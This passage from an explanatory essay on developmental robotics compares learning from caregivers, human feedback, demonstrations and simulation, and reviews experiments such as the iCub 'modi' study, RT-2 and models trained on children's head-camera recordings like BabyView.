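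This reply works better for skills than for character, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. A robot rewarded for following a gaze learns what brings the reward. None of the robots described here became more considerate from being treated well. Even the language models depend on training methods that people designed, which fits the essay's claim that the hard part is building a learner that takes the right things from its surroundings.

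The objection also weakens the claim that machines need nurture. If care matters only to a learner built to respond to it, a designer can avoid the need for care by leaving out that response. A designer who copied a child's emotional responses so that the machine could benefit from a good upbringing would also create a machine that a bad upbringing could damage.

### What could replace a caregiver?

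Language models learn mainly from human writing, which contains a huge amount of teaching. Textbooks put easy material before hard, and answers on internet forums often address a particular person's mistake. Babies seem unable to learn from recordings in this way. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl's group gave American nine-month-olds 12 sessions of Mandarin, either with a live speaker or on recordings. Only the babies who had a live speaker got better at telling Mandarin sounds apart. The need for a live teacher therefore seems specific to babies, not a general requirement for learning.

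According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), the psychologist Caroline Rowland attributes children's fast language learning to using all their senses, exploring and dealing with other people. A machine can learn language without any of this, but it might need far more text, so Rowland could still be right. Unlike a collection of text, a teacher can also notice when a particular learner is confused.

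Human feedback restores some of that response. In 2022, OpenAI described how about 40 contractors had helped to train a language model called InstructGPT. They wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. A second network, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score that matched the rankings:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

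If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Researchers then trained the language model on many more requests, using the reward model to score its answers. A few people's judgements could therefore guide far more training than those people could have supervised themselves. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger that had only been pretrained.

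Turing's complaint about rewards and punishments still applies, because choosing the better of two answers gives a language model at most one bit of information. This feedback works because the model has already learned to write, so people only need to tell it which kind of answer they want. Someone teaching an untrained robot to hold a pen would have to communicate much more.

A language model could also act as the tutor. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) used several models to tell a developmental robot what people want from it. One model turns a vague request into a clear one, asking questions until the user agrees with the result. A second breaks the request into goals and gives each a weight. A third writes a formula for each goal, called a drive, which is zero when the robot has achieved the goal and increases with the robot's distance from it. For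 "object in hand", for example, the drive could be the distance between the hand and the object, which the robot still has to learn how to reduce.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested how well the system understood people by giving it 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. The system produced usable goals and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot. The language models do only part of a caregiver's job, since they give the robot goals but don't monitor its practice or help when it gets stuck.

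Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, comes closer to that. It gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the code for a simulated robot's surroundings, and GPT-4 generated 16 reward formulas. Eureka trained the robot with each formula, gave GPT-4 a report on how the best one had worked, and prompted it for improved versions. After several rounds, Eureka's rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

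Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to any position, then learned the spinning sequence. A hand trained to spin the pen from scratch couldn't complete one cycle. The researchers, not GPT-4, chose to teach the task in two steps.

Eureka trains a new pupil for each reward formula and keeps the best, whereas a parent raises the same child throughout. Its method is close to Turing's plan of teaching one child machine after another. This is easy in a simulator, where a dropped pen reappears in the hand and the program has the exact position of every finger. In a real kitchen, someone may have to pick up the pen each time, which would limit how fast the robot can learn.

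## What have developmental robots learned to do, and where have they stopped?

Developmental robots have learned to steer their cameras, reach for objects, push furniture, use simple tools and connect a few words with things. A robot usually learned one of these skills in minutes or hours, and its designers supplied the others. No robot has developed all the way from babbling to conversation, so the best evidence for each skill comes from a different robot.

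### Controlling a body

A robot can learn how its own body is arranged. *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011), a survey of programs that try to acquire common sense as infants do, describes a method that David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers published in 1997. Their program started with no information about what its robot's sensors measured or what its motors did. It grouped sensors whose readings tended to agree, since neighbouring sensors usually detect similar things, and used this to estimate the sensors' layout. It then tried the motors to find out what kinds of movement they caused. Finally, it learned behaviours such as following a wall by keeping one distance reading constant.

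A robot could calibrate its sensors if it knew how far it had moved, but it needs calibrated sensors to measure that. In 2006, Daniel Stronger and Peter Stone showed that an AIBO robot dog could start with poorly calibrated sensors and motors and use each to improve the calibration of the other.

Mark Lee's group at Aberystwyth University used a form of maturation to teach robots to reach. The robot acts under restrictions until it stops finding anything new to do, and then the program lifts a restriction (Johnston, 2023, *The Construction of Reality in an AI*). The group suggested starting with large limb movements, then adding touch, hearing and sight, and leaving fine control until last. In 2014, the group reported that the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, had progressed in this way from uncontrolled babbling to reaching for things it saw and handling them in simple ways.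 The iCub was unusual in acquiring several skills one after another, although its designers had chosen the restrictions.

Grasping unfamiliar objects took much more practice. In 2016, Google researchers reported that a set of between 6 and 14 robot arms had made more than 800,000 attempts to pick things out of bins over two months. Nobody showed the arms how to grasp. They started with random movements, and a network learned to predict from the camera picture whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. The arms became fairly good at picking up objects they had never handled. The project relied on the same kind of trial and error as developmental robotics, though it did not come from that field, and it used far more trials than a developmental laboratory could usually run.

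### Objects and tools

Joseph Modayil and Kuipers had a mobile robot learn about office furniture. The robot tracked objects as it moved, stored their shapes and later recognized the objects by shape. It also tried random motor commands and looked for sequences that changed one thing at a time, such as its distance from an object. In this way it learned to approach objects and push them, though it could push only a bin and not a chair.

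An infant also has to learn that objects continue to exist when it can't see or feel them. In 1991, Gary Drescher tested whether a simulated baby with a hand, an eye and a mouth could learn a simple version of this on a 7-by-7 grid. The program learned rules that each had a context, an action and a result. One rule was that if the hand was in front of the mouth and moved back, the hand would touch the mouth.

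The program's rules for grabbing objects were unreliable because the objects sometimes moved by themselves. To handle this, the program created a new internal marker, which it switched on when a grab had recently worked and off when grabbing stopped working. The marker was usually on when an object was there, even though no sensor detected this directly, so it served as a crude stand-in for the idea of an object. Guerin considers this promising but thinks the grid was too simple for the program to learn common sense.

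Alexander Stoytchev's robot learned to use tools. It first built a model of its own arm by motor babbling. When it picked up a stick, it extended this model to include the stick as part of the hand. Stoytchev gave it a hockey puck to move and five tools, including a straight stick, an L-shaped one and a T-shaped one. The robot pushed, pulled and swept with each tool and recorded how the puck moved. It could then use this record to plan a series of movements to reach a goal.

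Stoytchev had programmed the pushing, pulling and sweeping, and the robot could not invent another way to use a tool. It also took no account of a tool's shape. If someone handed it a sixth stick with a hook, it would have to try everything again, even if it had already learned to pull the puck with a very similar hook.

### The iCub learns "modi"

The robot DeeChee learned to say words without connecting them to anything. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) studied how learners connect a name to an object that is out of sight when they hear the name. Toddlers can do this, and Morse and colleagues suspected that toddlers use the position of their own bodies to do it.

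Their iCub had three groups of simulated nerve cells, one for words, one for the appearance of objects and one for posture (the joint angles of the eyes, head and torso). The program strengthened links between cells that were active together. Words and appearances had no direct links, so the robot could connect them only through posture. The designers had also given the robot speech recognition, a tendency to turn towards anything that moved, and the ability to reach.

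The robot had two objects, a red ball and a yellow cup. In half the runs the ball was the target, the object it was supposed to learn the name of, and in the other half the cup was. The experiment went like this:

1. The experimenter showed the robot the target 25 cm to one side, so that it had to turn and look down.
2. The experimenter showed it the other object on the other side, then repeated both presentations.
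3. With no object in view, the experimenter drew the robot's attention to the target's usual place and said "modi".
4. The experimenter showed both objects again, each in its usual place, without naming them.
5. The experimenter put both objects together in a new place and said "modi".

Morse and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times and, before each run, erased what the robot had learned. The robot turned and reached for the target in 71% of tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It could find the target in a new place because hearing the word activated the posture, which activated the target's appearance, and the robot then looked for something that matched.

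The robot's success depended on posture. When the objects swapped sides during the early presentations, so that neither was consistently linked to one posture, the robot chose the target only 46% of the time. It also did no better than chance when it changed between sitting and standing only while it heard the name.

The robot's failure led Morse and colleagues to try an experiment that nobody had tried on children. They tested 64 toddlers aged 16 months, who sat or stood on a parent's lap. Toddlers who kept the same posture chose the right object 71% of the time, while those who changed posture when the object was named chose it 41% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance.

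In a further experiment, the toddlers could see the target while they heard its name, but in the place where the other object had always been. They later picked the wrong object more often than chance. This error largely disappeared when they changed posture for the naming, so the change didn't simply distract them. Morse and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. For example, changing posture could mark the naming as a separate event in the child's memory.

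The experiment is a good argument for the field's second aim, testing theories about infants, because the robot's behavior led to a surprising prediction that tests with children confirmed. It is a very small demonstration of language learning, with one word, two objects and a success rate too low for a useful household robot. The method may also be hard to extend. A child at a dinner table sees a cup, a spoon and a plate from almost the same posture, so posture alone could not distinguish their names.

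### Combining verbs and nouns

A child who understands "push the cup" and "lift the spoon" can usually follow "push the spoon" without practising it. Jun Tani's laboratory in Okinawa studied how a robot might learn to do the same. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, and a version appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025 (OIST, *CNRU Annual Report FY2024*, 2025).

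A robot arm worked with coloured blocks 5 cm wide. It could grasp a block, move it in one of four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow block. These eight actions, with five colours of block, made 40 commands, such as "move red left". A conventional program controlled the arm while the researchers recorded its joint angles and a video of 64 by 64 pixels. They recorded each command ten times, with the blocks in different places.

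The learning system had one network for pictures, one for joint angles and one for words. A further network tied them together. It represented each sentence by a list of ten numbers, and training penalised any difference between this list and the list that the movement side of the system produced:

binding error = k × Σ (mₜ − s)²

Here, s is the list for the sentence, mₜ is the list that the movement side produces at step t, and k, set at 100, is the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over all the steps of a movement, so the system had to connect the whole movement with one sentence. Commands that required similar movements ended up with similar lists. When the vocabulary was large, the actions also formed roughly the same pattern for each colour. The system could therefore place an untrained command such as "move green left" in this pattern using what it had learned about green blocks and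 about moving other blocks left.

To carry out a command, the system kept its parameters fixed and adjusted its internal state over 50 rounds until it predicted the requested sentence. It then produced the joint angles and the video that should go with that sentence. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared these with recordings of the real arm. Lower scores are better:

| Commands used in training | Error on trained commands, blocks in new places | Error on untrained commands |
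|---|---|---|
| 32 of 40 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 16 of 40 | 0.034 | 0.071 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.041 | 0.123 |

When trained on 32 of the 40 commands, the system did almost as well on untrained commands as on trained ones. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that a larger vocabulary makes it easier to generalise. The larger vocabularies also came with more recordings, but that can't fully explain the result, because training on 7 of 9 commands worked slightly better than training on 16 of 40. The share of possible combinations the learner has met also seems to matter. OIST reports the same benefit from variety in its later curiosity experiment.

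Vijayaraghavan and colleagues hope that the experience a robot needs will grow with the number of words it knows, rather than the number of commands those words can form. A robot that knows 100 verbs, 100 nouns and 100 adjectives could receive a million different commands, but might need practice only in proportion to its 300 words. They have not tested this at a larger scale, so it is not known how much training a robot with a large vocabulary would need.

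The error score makes the system look better than it was. When it failed, it usually made a smooth movement but chose the wrong colour or action, and the error score for such a mistake could still be fairly low. The system also did the task in reverse, producing the sentence from a recording. After training on 32 commands, it got 71% of untrained sentences right, and only 72.5% of trained ones.

The arm never carried out the plans. Each took several minutes to compute, and a mistake of one pixel in such a coarse picture could put the hand several centimetres off target. Sharper pictures would reduce the error to less than a centimetre but take even longer to process.

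The system also skipped most of what developmental roboticists mean by development. It learned from a fixed set of recordings of a program that could already do the job, without babbling, exploring or having a teacher who responded to it. The researchers say that later work should have the system learn gradually, as children do, and interact with people. Their experiment is evidence about how to combine words and actions, but not about whether a childhood is necessary.

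### A verdict from sympathetic reviewers

In a 2011 survey, Guerin judged developmental systems by whether they could keep developing until they had a reasonable amount of human common sense, and wrote that this goal was "still a long way off". Stefik and Price (2023) reached much the same conclusion in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, that developmental robotics had not produced robust adult-level competence. Guerin, Stefik and Price all argue in favour of the developmental approach, so hostility towards it can't explain their conclusions.

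Stefik and Price say that developmental robots have stopped at around the abilities of a two-year-old, just before speech becomes fluent, and they call this limit the Toddler Barrier. Their main example is ITALK, a project in which several groups used the iCub to study language. By 2014, the project had demonstrated a robot that linked words to objects, then to actions and attributes, and then learned some simple grammar. The groups built this demonstration by combining systems they had developed separately. Beyond the Toddler Barrier, Stefik and Price see a Reading Barrier, which a robot would cross by learning from books and websites while judging how far to trust them.

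No robot can do everything a toddler can. Stefik and Price describe a toddler who sees his father approach a closet with his arms full, leaves his blocks and opens the door. The boy has to know how doors work, recognize what his father wants, see that the plan will fail and think of a way to help. ITALK's robot could do some of the things that two-year-olds do with words, but it couldn't have helped the way this boy did.

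### Why they stopped

The obvious explanation for why these robots stopped where they did is lack of time. The robot dog on the play mat learned for less than a day, and the iCub heard "modi" on one occasion in each run. A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has about 8,000 hours of experience by age two. If robots learned as fast as children, we still shouldn't expect much from them after less than a day.

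More time would not have helped some of these robots. The robot dog looked for activities in which it was improving, but a play mat with a few toys offered little variety. Guerin makes a similar point about a robot that Harold Chaput taught to collect balls. It had five sensors, each of which could detect only whether something was in one part of the robot's view, and its world contained identical balls on a flat floor. It is hard to imagine what else the robot could have learned once it could collect them efficiently.

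Guerin uses containers to illustrate how much a world has to include. A program can store whether a ball is inside a box as a yes or no. A child also learns that things can be partly inside, too big to fit, squeezed in together or leaking out, and later uses these ideas to understand other subjects. Guerin thinks a rich enough simulated world could teach this. Rodney Brooks's argument that AI has to learn in the real world is therefore stronger than it needs to be.

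Researchers also tended to study one skill at a time. In 2015, Angelo Cangelosi and Matthew Schlesinger, who wrote a standard textbook on developmental robotics, attributed this to the field's youth and to the difficulty of building a robot that learns language through its body. In most studies, researchers assume that the robot already has the earlier skills and examine a single mechanism. This keeps the experiments clear, but researchers rarely find out whether one learned skill can support the next.

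Guerin considers this the central failure and explains it with an example from the psychologist Jean Piaget. An infant who sees someone use a stick to bring a toy closer may copy the action by hitting the toy, but at first doesn't understand the toy's small movements. After learning more about how objects move, the infant notices that some hits bring the toy nearer and begins to adjust them. Learning to steer the toy this way leads to further skills.

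The infant here changes an old skill by using it in a new way, and does so because its earlier learning lets it notice something new. Guerin could not find both of these in any one robot. The robot dog did combine looking with biting, but it moved on because it had stopped improving at the earlier activity, and it never reshaped biting into something else. In 2005, Christopher Prince and colleagues had likewise found that robots could develop from one stage to another but then stopped. There was no full evidence of a robot using its new skills as a basis for further development.

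Computation was another limit. Drescher's program kept every intermediate rule it formed and updated its statistics on all of them at every step, which became extremely slow even on a grid of 49 squares. More than thirty years later, Tani's group still could not run its system in real time. Fragile bodies were a further limit, because a robot that explores freely will fall over and hit things.

More money could pay for longer runs, stronger bodies and faster computers, but it might not solve Guerin's problem of how a learner reorganises what it knows. No developmental robot has had a rich home environment, a durable body and a year of continuous learning, so we can't tell from the record which explanation matters most. Advocates still have no example of a machine that became competent through development.

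### Robots that learn from people's demonstrations

Today's leading robots mostly start with human knowledge. In one common method, people operate robots by remote control, and a network learns from the recordings to predict the next movement from the camera image. Google used this method for RT-1, presented in 2022. Over 17 months, operators collected about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots, covering more than 700 tasks.

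In 2023, Google's RT-2 added a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web to answer questions about pictures. Google trained it further on robot recordings, with each movement written as a short string of numbers in place of words. In situations the recordings did not cover, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time and RT-1 about 32%. When someone asked for an object that could serve as a hammer, RT-2 chose a rock. Stoytchev's robot could only have discovered that a rock would work by trying each object.

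RT-2 could pick up the rock, but it had not learned to hammer. Google's researchers found that material from the web helped the robot recognize and reason about new things, while its physical skills still came only from the demonstrations.

Companies have therefore collected far more recordings of movement. The totals make the robots in developmental laboratories look like newborns:

| System | Experience used in training |
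|---|---|
| Robot dog on a play mat, 2007 | Nearly a day |
| Tani laboratory's arm, 2025 | At most 320 recorded movements |
| Google's RT-1, 2022 | About 130,000 demonstrations |
| Physical Intelligence's π0, 2024 | About 10,000 hours of robot recordings |
| Generalist's GEN-0, 2025 | About 270,000 hours of recorded object handling |
| OpenAI's robot hand, 2019 | About 13,000 years in simulation |

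Generalist, an American company, collected 270,000 hours of recordings, which someone awake for 16 hours a day would need 46 years to live through. It recorded in many places at once, and said in November 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also found that performance on later tasks improved predictably with more data. Developmental robotics has no comparable measurement from which a sponsor could predict what another thousand hours of exploration would achieve.

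The extra data allowed robots to do longer and less predictable jobs. The American company Physical Intelligence trained π0 to fold laundry taken from a dryer. In April 2025, its successor π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, and more than 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other types of robot and the web. These robots still made mistakes, but they worked with more kinds of objects than any developmental robot had.

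Simulation can also speed up practice. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics chip. The copies learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and what they learned worked on a real robot.

### Developmental ideas in mainstream robots

Some of these systems do use developmental ideas. In the walking experiment, a simulated robot that crossed one piece of ground successfully moved on to harder ground, so each robot followed its own curriculum. OpenAI used a similar approach to train the robot hand listed in the table to turn a Rubik's Cube. Training began in one fixed simulation, and whenever the hand did well enough, the program allowed more variation in properties such as friction and the size of the cube. This resembles the Aberystwyth method of lifting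 a restriction once the learner has nothing new to find, although OpenAI added the variation mainly to prepare the hand for the real world. An ordinary program calculated which turns would solve the cube, and the hand succeeded with the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

Physical Intelligence added practice and correction to its robot training in November 2025. Its π*0.6 model started with demonstrations, then made its own attempts while people stepped in to correct mistakes, much as caregivers scaffold a child's learning. The added training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed in an hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

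Infants handle objects for months before they speak, and the iCub experiments likewise tried to build language on bodily experience. RT-2 learned in a different order, with language and pictures first and movement last. Systems like RT-2 also start with a full-sized body, and curiosity plays little part in their training. Their success shows that a robot can learn useful household work without retracing infancy, but it depends on demonstrations from adults who already have the skills.

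Mainstream robots have not reached adult physical competence either. In October 2026, *Physical AI* still described the field's task as moving from narrow automation to more general ability. The comparison therefore suggests that demonstrations and simulation have been the faster route so far, but leaves open whether they can produce adult competence.

### The kindergarten in a former steelworks

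Richard Sutton expected reinforcement learning to become more developmental. Johnston quotes his 1999 prediction that the field would spend decades on constructivism, the idea that a mind builds its own way of representing the world. Sutton's Openmind team and Tashan Technology opened a robot kindergarten in Beijing on 1 September 2026 to test something like this on physical machines.

It aims to have robots learn from experience and keep learning once they are in use. Most robots stop learning when their training ends, Kris De Asis, a senior researcher at Openmind, told China Economic Net (*Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing*, 2026). If a factory arm's joints wear loose, an engineer has to restore them. A robot that kept learning could adjust its movements instead.

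The site has a testing zone, a learning zone and an interaction zone. According to People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026), the first phase aims to have robots run longer, sustain less damage and recharge themselves. After that, the team wants them to distinguish themselves from their surroundings, control their movements, handle objects and eventually cooperate. Infants develop in roughly this order. One robot in the testing zone says "ouch" when someone grips its arm firmly, and Tashan and Openmind have announced seven joint research topics that include sensing touch and pain.

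The most concrete result so far is a small, spider-like robot that learned to move forward in about 40 minutes. It had no previous training, and its only reward was for moving ahead. Learning this quickly is impressive for a physical machine but not new. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that a four-legged robot had learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. Between real steps, it practised using a world model that predicted the results of its actions.

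De Asis calls the spider a very specific case and says it isn't clear how long a more capable robot would need to learn general skills. Zhang (2026) reports in *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* that a humanoid has many more things to control, including its balance, energy use and temperature. De Asis accepts that learning from experience is slower than imitation, but argues that the benefits will come later. For now, Zhang expects this kind of learning to supplement demonstrations and simulation, not replace them.

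Hardware is the immediate problem. "If it can't make a mistake, then it can't learn," De Asis said, and a robot that breaks after a few falls can't make many mistakes. Some of the project's first work was therefore on tougher bodies and fixed reflexes that protect a robot when its sensors detect dangerous contact or heat. Even in this project, designers build in some knowledge that would be impractical to learn by trial and error. During a media tour at the opening, people steered the robots by remote control, so the robots' running and waving did not demonstrate anything they had learned.

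De Asis thinks people may be too impatient with robots. Babies take years to master grasping, and waiting as long for a robot could be worthwhile if its owners then copied what it had learned to other robots, as Weng and colleagues proposed. Copying should work best between robots with nearly identical bodies, since a longer arm or a weaker motor needs different commands to make the same movement. The design would therefore have to stay much the same until the first robot had finished learning.

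## How much can an AI system learn from what one child sees and hears?

Developmental robots have never had anything like a child's experience, so their failures can't show whether that experience would have been enough. Researchers have partly worked around this problem by recording what a child sees and hears, training a model only on those recordings, and testing it on things the child can do.

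If the model matches the child at some skill, ordinary learning from childhood data is enough for that skill. A failure is harder to interpret because it could have several causes. The recordings may leave out something the child had, such as touch. The child may have started with useful priors, which are assumptions or ways of representing the world that a learner has before it sees any data. Or a better training method might succeed with the same recordings.

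### Words from one child's head camera

Researchers began with words and the objects they name. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) used raw video from infants' head cameras and records of where the infants were looking. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used video from only one boy, who wore a camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The study drew on 61 hours of his video, containing 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

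Their model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less similar when they don't. For each frame, the program calculates how likely each utterance in a batch is to belong to it:

probability of utterance i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

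Here sᵢ is the similarity between the frame and utterance i, the sum runs over all utterances in the batch, and τ sets how much a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose there are three utterances, and s/τ is 2 for the right one and 1 and 0 for the others. The program gives the right one a probability of 67%, and training adjusts the networks to raise this. Training also works in reverse, matching frames to each utterance.

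Nobody gave the model a list of objects or told it what any word meant. It could learn "ball" only because people say the word more often when a ball is in view. Nagai's robot learned to follow a gaze from the same kind of evidence.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues had it choose which of four pictures matched a word. They compared it with a version trained on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances, and with CLIP, a similar OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

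| Model | 22 words, pictures from the boy's own videos | 64 words, objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Trained on shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained on the boy's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The model did almost as well as CLIP on scenes from the boy's own life, but much worse on unfamiliar pictures. Some words were also rare in the recordings. "Ball" had 481 examples, while "pizza" and "kayak" had three each. Other mistakes came from the boy's habits. His family mostly said "hand" when he was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" to sand.

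According to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, the psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who was not involved, called the work "an elegant demonstration" that infants may not need many specialized built-in mechanisms. The work is good evidence that simple association can get word learning started, but it doesn't show that association is enough for the rest, since children understand about 300 words on average by 18 to 24 months. That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, though, because it received data from only about 1% of the boy's waking hours during that period and roughly the same share of the words he heard.

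One boy's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from him and two other children. They trained separate models on each child's data, and for all three children the models learned to link words with objects. The network's design made only a modest difference, and the recordings seemed to matter more.

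### Learning how things move

BabyView is a larger collection of head-camera videos, mostly from children at home. The 2025 release has 868 hours from 34 children, most of them between five months and three years old. About 100 hours come from older children at a preschool. If a child is awake for ten hours a day, the collection amounts to about three months of one child's waking life.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used these videos to teach a model about the physical world without words. They took pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart and cut each frame into 1,024 patches. The model received the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the patches in the second, and had to predict the rest.

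The first frame shows the model what everything looks like but not how it will move. The few visible patches of the second frame show how some parts have moved, but they cover too little of the scene for the model to fill in the rest from them alone. The model can therefore predict well only by learning which things move together and how.

"Zero-shot" means that the model does a task without any training examples of that task. Aw and colleagues do this by changing the input slightly and comparing the model's two predictions, with and without the change:

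| Task | How the researchers get an answer | Result after training on BabyView |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a point has moved | Add a white dot at that point in the first frame and see where the dot appears in the prediction | Competitive with specialized programs on real videos, slightly worse on computer-generated ones |
| Judge which of two points is farther away | Track both points between pictures taken from two positions, like a pair of eyes; the nearer point shifts more | Over 90% correct |
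| Find the edges of an object | Move one patch of the object and see what moves with it | Similar to several programs trained on labelled pictures, slightly worse than the best |
| Predict what happens when a hand moves something | Show the model where the hand ends up | Close to 100% in almost every category |

Unlike the specialized programs, this model had not trained on examples with the right answers. Aw and colleagues then trained another version on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded when the child was between 9 and 30 months old, and it did about as well on most tasks. They also tried showing it the child's videos only once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods of up to a day. This hardly affected the results, although a network trained this way could easily have forgotten the earlier material.

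The results depended heavily on the method. The model did much worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, came close to 100% on the hand-and-object test after its usual training on far more video, but a version trained only on BabyView did not. A poor result from one method therefore doesn't prove that the videos lack the necessary information.

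The hand-and-object test is fairly lenient. It counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to what happened than the starting picture was, so a blurry prediction can pass. The model also has no memory beyond two frames, so it can't keep track of a toy hidden behind a cushion. Infants learn in their first year that hidden objects still exist.

The model also had help from researchers that a child doesn't get. Aw and colleagues designed each method of questioning it, such as adding the white dot. They suggest that evolution may have given the brain fixed circuits that do similar work, and they describe their position as a middle way between learning everything and being born with knowledge. If so, Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook would still hold, but the child would also be born with ways to look up what is later written in it.

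The model's abilities appeared at different times. It reached 80% of its eventual improvement in judging depth after less than 5% of its training, but needed 70% to get that far in finding the edges of objects. As with the robot dog on its play mat, the stages appeared without any growth in the learner. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test was. They trained the smaller of two versions in about 11 hours on 32 chips, while a child would take about 95 days to gather the same amount of waking experience.

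### The same videos, but few words

A month later, a team led by Meta reported much less encouraging results from almost the same videos. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist, worked on both projects. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 863 hours of BabyView videos and transcripts of their speech.

Lin and colleagues tried two standard designs. The contrastive model learned to match video frames with utterances, much like the 2024 model, and the generative model learned to produce the text that went with a picture. They also trained both designs on videos from adults' head cameras, on instructional videos and on captioned photographs, keeping the amount of material similar.

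The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. Its vocabulary comes from each model's own training material, so that no model fails just because a word is new to it. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

Lin and colleagues also measured how closely the words in each collection matched the pictures. They used an existing model to score how similar each picture was to its words, then shuffled the words among the pictures and scored the new pairs. The alignment score compares the two sets of scores. It is 0 if the real pairs look no better matched than the shuffled ones, and 1 if the two sets don't overlap.

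| Training material | Alignment | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

After training on three months' worth of a child's waking experience, the models did barely better than guessing. The off-the-shelf models that Lin and colleagues tested, trained on far more data, scored between 79% and 93%.

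To check that alignment was the cause, Lin and colleagues gave some of the captioned photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2% when three-quarters were wrong, and to 48.8% when all of them were. This supports their explanation, but it also shows that the contrastive model is robust to many wrong captions, since it learned more from photographs with 75% wrong captions than from BabyView. The generative model was much less robust, and its score fell almost to chance when three-quarters of the captions were wrong.

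The models could learn something about language from transcripts of what people said around the children, but they couldn't connect it to what the children saw. A text network trained on the transcripts alone scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and meaning where guessing gives 50%. Training it to match the text with the video lowered the score slightly, to 71.4%.

### How both results can be right

Aw and colleagues tested a model on how objects move, while Lin and colleagues tested one on what objects are called. A model can identify a cup as a single object, and predict that it will move when a hand pushes it, without having a word for it. Aw and colleagues say their work leaves open how children learn named categories.

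A model learning from video can also check its predictions about movement far more often than its guesses about names. At 30 frames a second, 868 hours of video contains about 94 million frames, and each shows what happened after the one before it. Speech rarely describes what the child is seeing. A father may say "we're going to Grandma's after lunch" while his daughter looks at a shoe. The model has to find the occasional useful pair of words and images among many like this one, and nothing marks which pairs are useful.

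The *EgoBabyVLM* result also looks less surprising beside the 2024 model's score on unfamiliar pictures. That test had four choices and this one has two, so the scores are easier to compare as a percentage of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The 2024 model covered 49% of that distance on scenes from the boy's own videos but only 13% on objects against a white background. The contrastive model trained on BabyView covered 7% on nouns and adjectives. The tests differ in other ways, but these results suggest that models trained on children's video learn names mainly for things that look familiar.

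Neither result shows that a child's recordings are insufficient for learning words. Lin and colleagues tested two common designs and have set up a public competition to do better with BabyView alone. They suggest that a better model would connect speech with events a little earlier or later, and would use pointing, gaze and the effects of actions. Human one-year-olds use several of these clues.

### A thousand days of speech

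BabyView covers many children but only a small part of each one's life. The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University instead put cameras and microphones in 15 family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used the speech around eight of the children, 1,900 to 6,600 hours for each. *Science* published the research later in the year.

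They trained a separate model for each child, starting with no knowledge of sounds or words:

1. The first part of the model divides speech into 20-millisecond pieces and learns to sort them into 512 types of sound.
2. The second part learns to predict the next type of sound from those before it.
3. The model receives one day's speech at a time, in the original order. The daily amount rises from two hours in the early months to eight hours at 14 months.
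4. After each day, the model goes over speech from that day and earlier ones, with recent days more likely to come up. This stands in for the way the brain may replay memories during sleep.

Raviv and colleagues counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. The models learned 36 to 38 of the 39 sounds that distinguish English words, and those with enough data learned thousands of words. Each month, parents had used a standard list to report which words their child understood. The models learned the 649 words from this list on nearly the same schedule as the children, with an average difference of 22 days.

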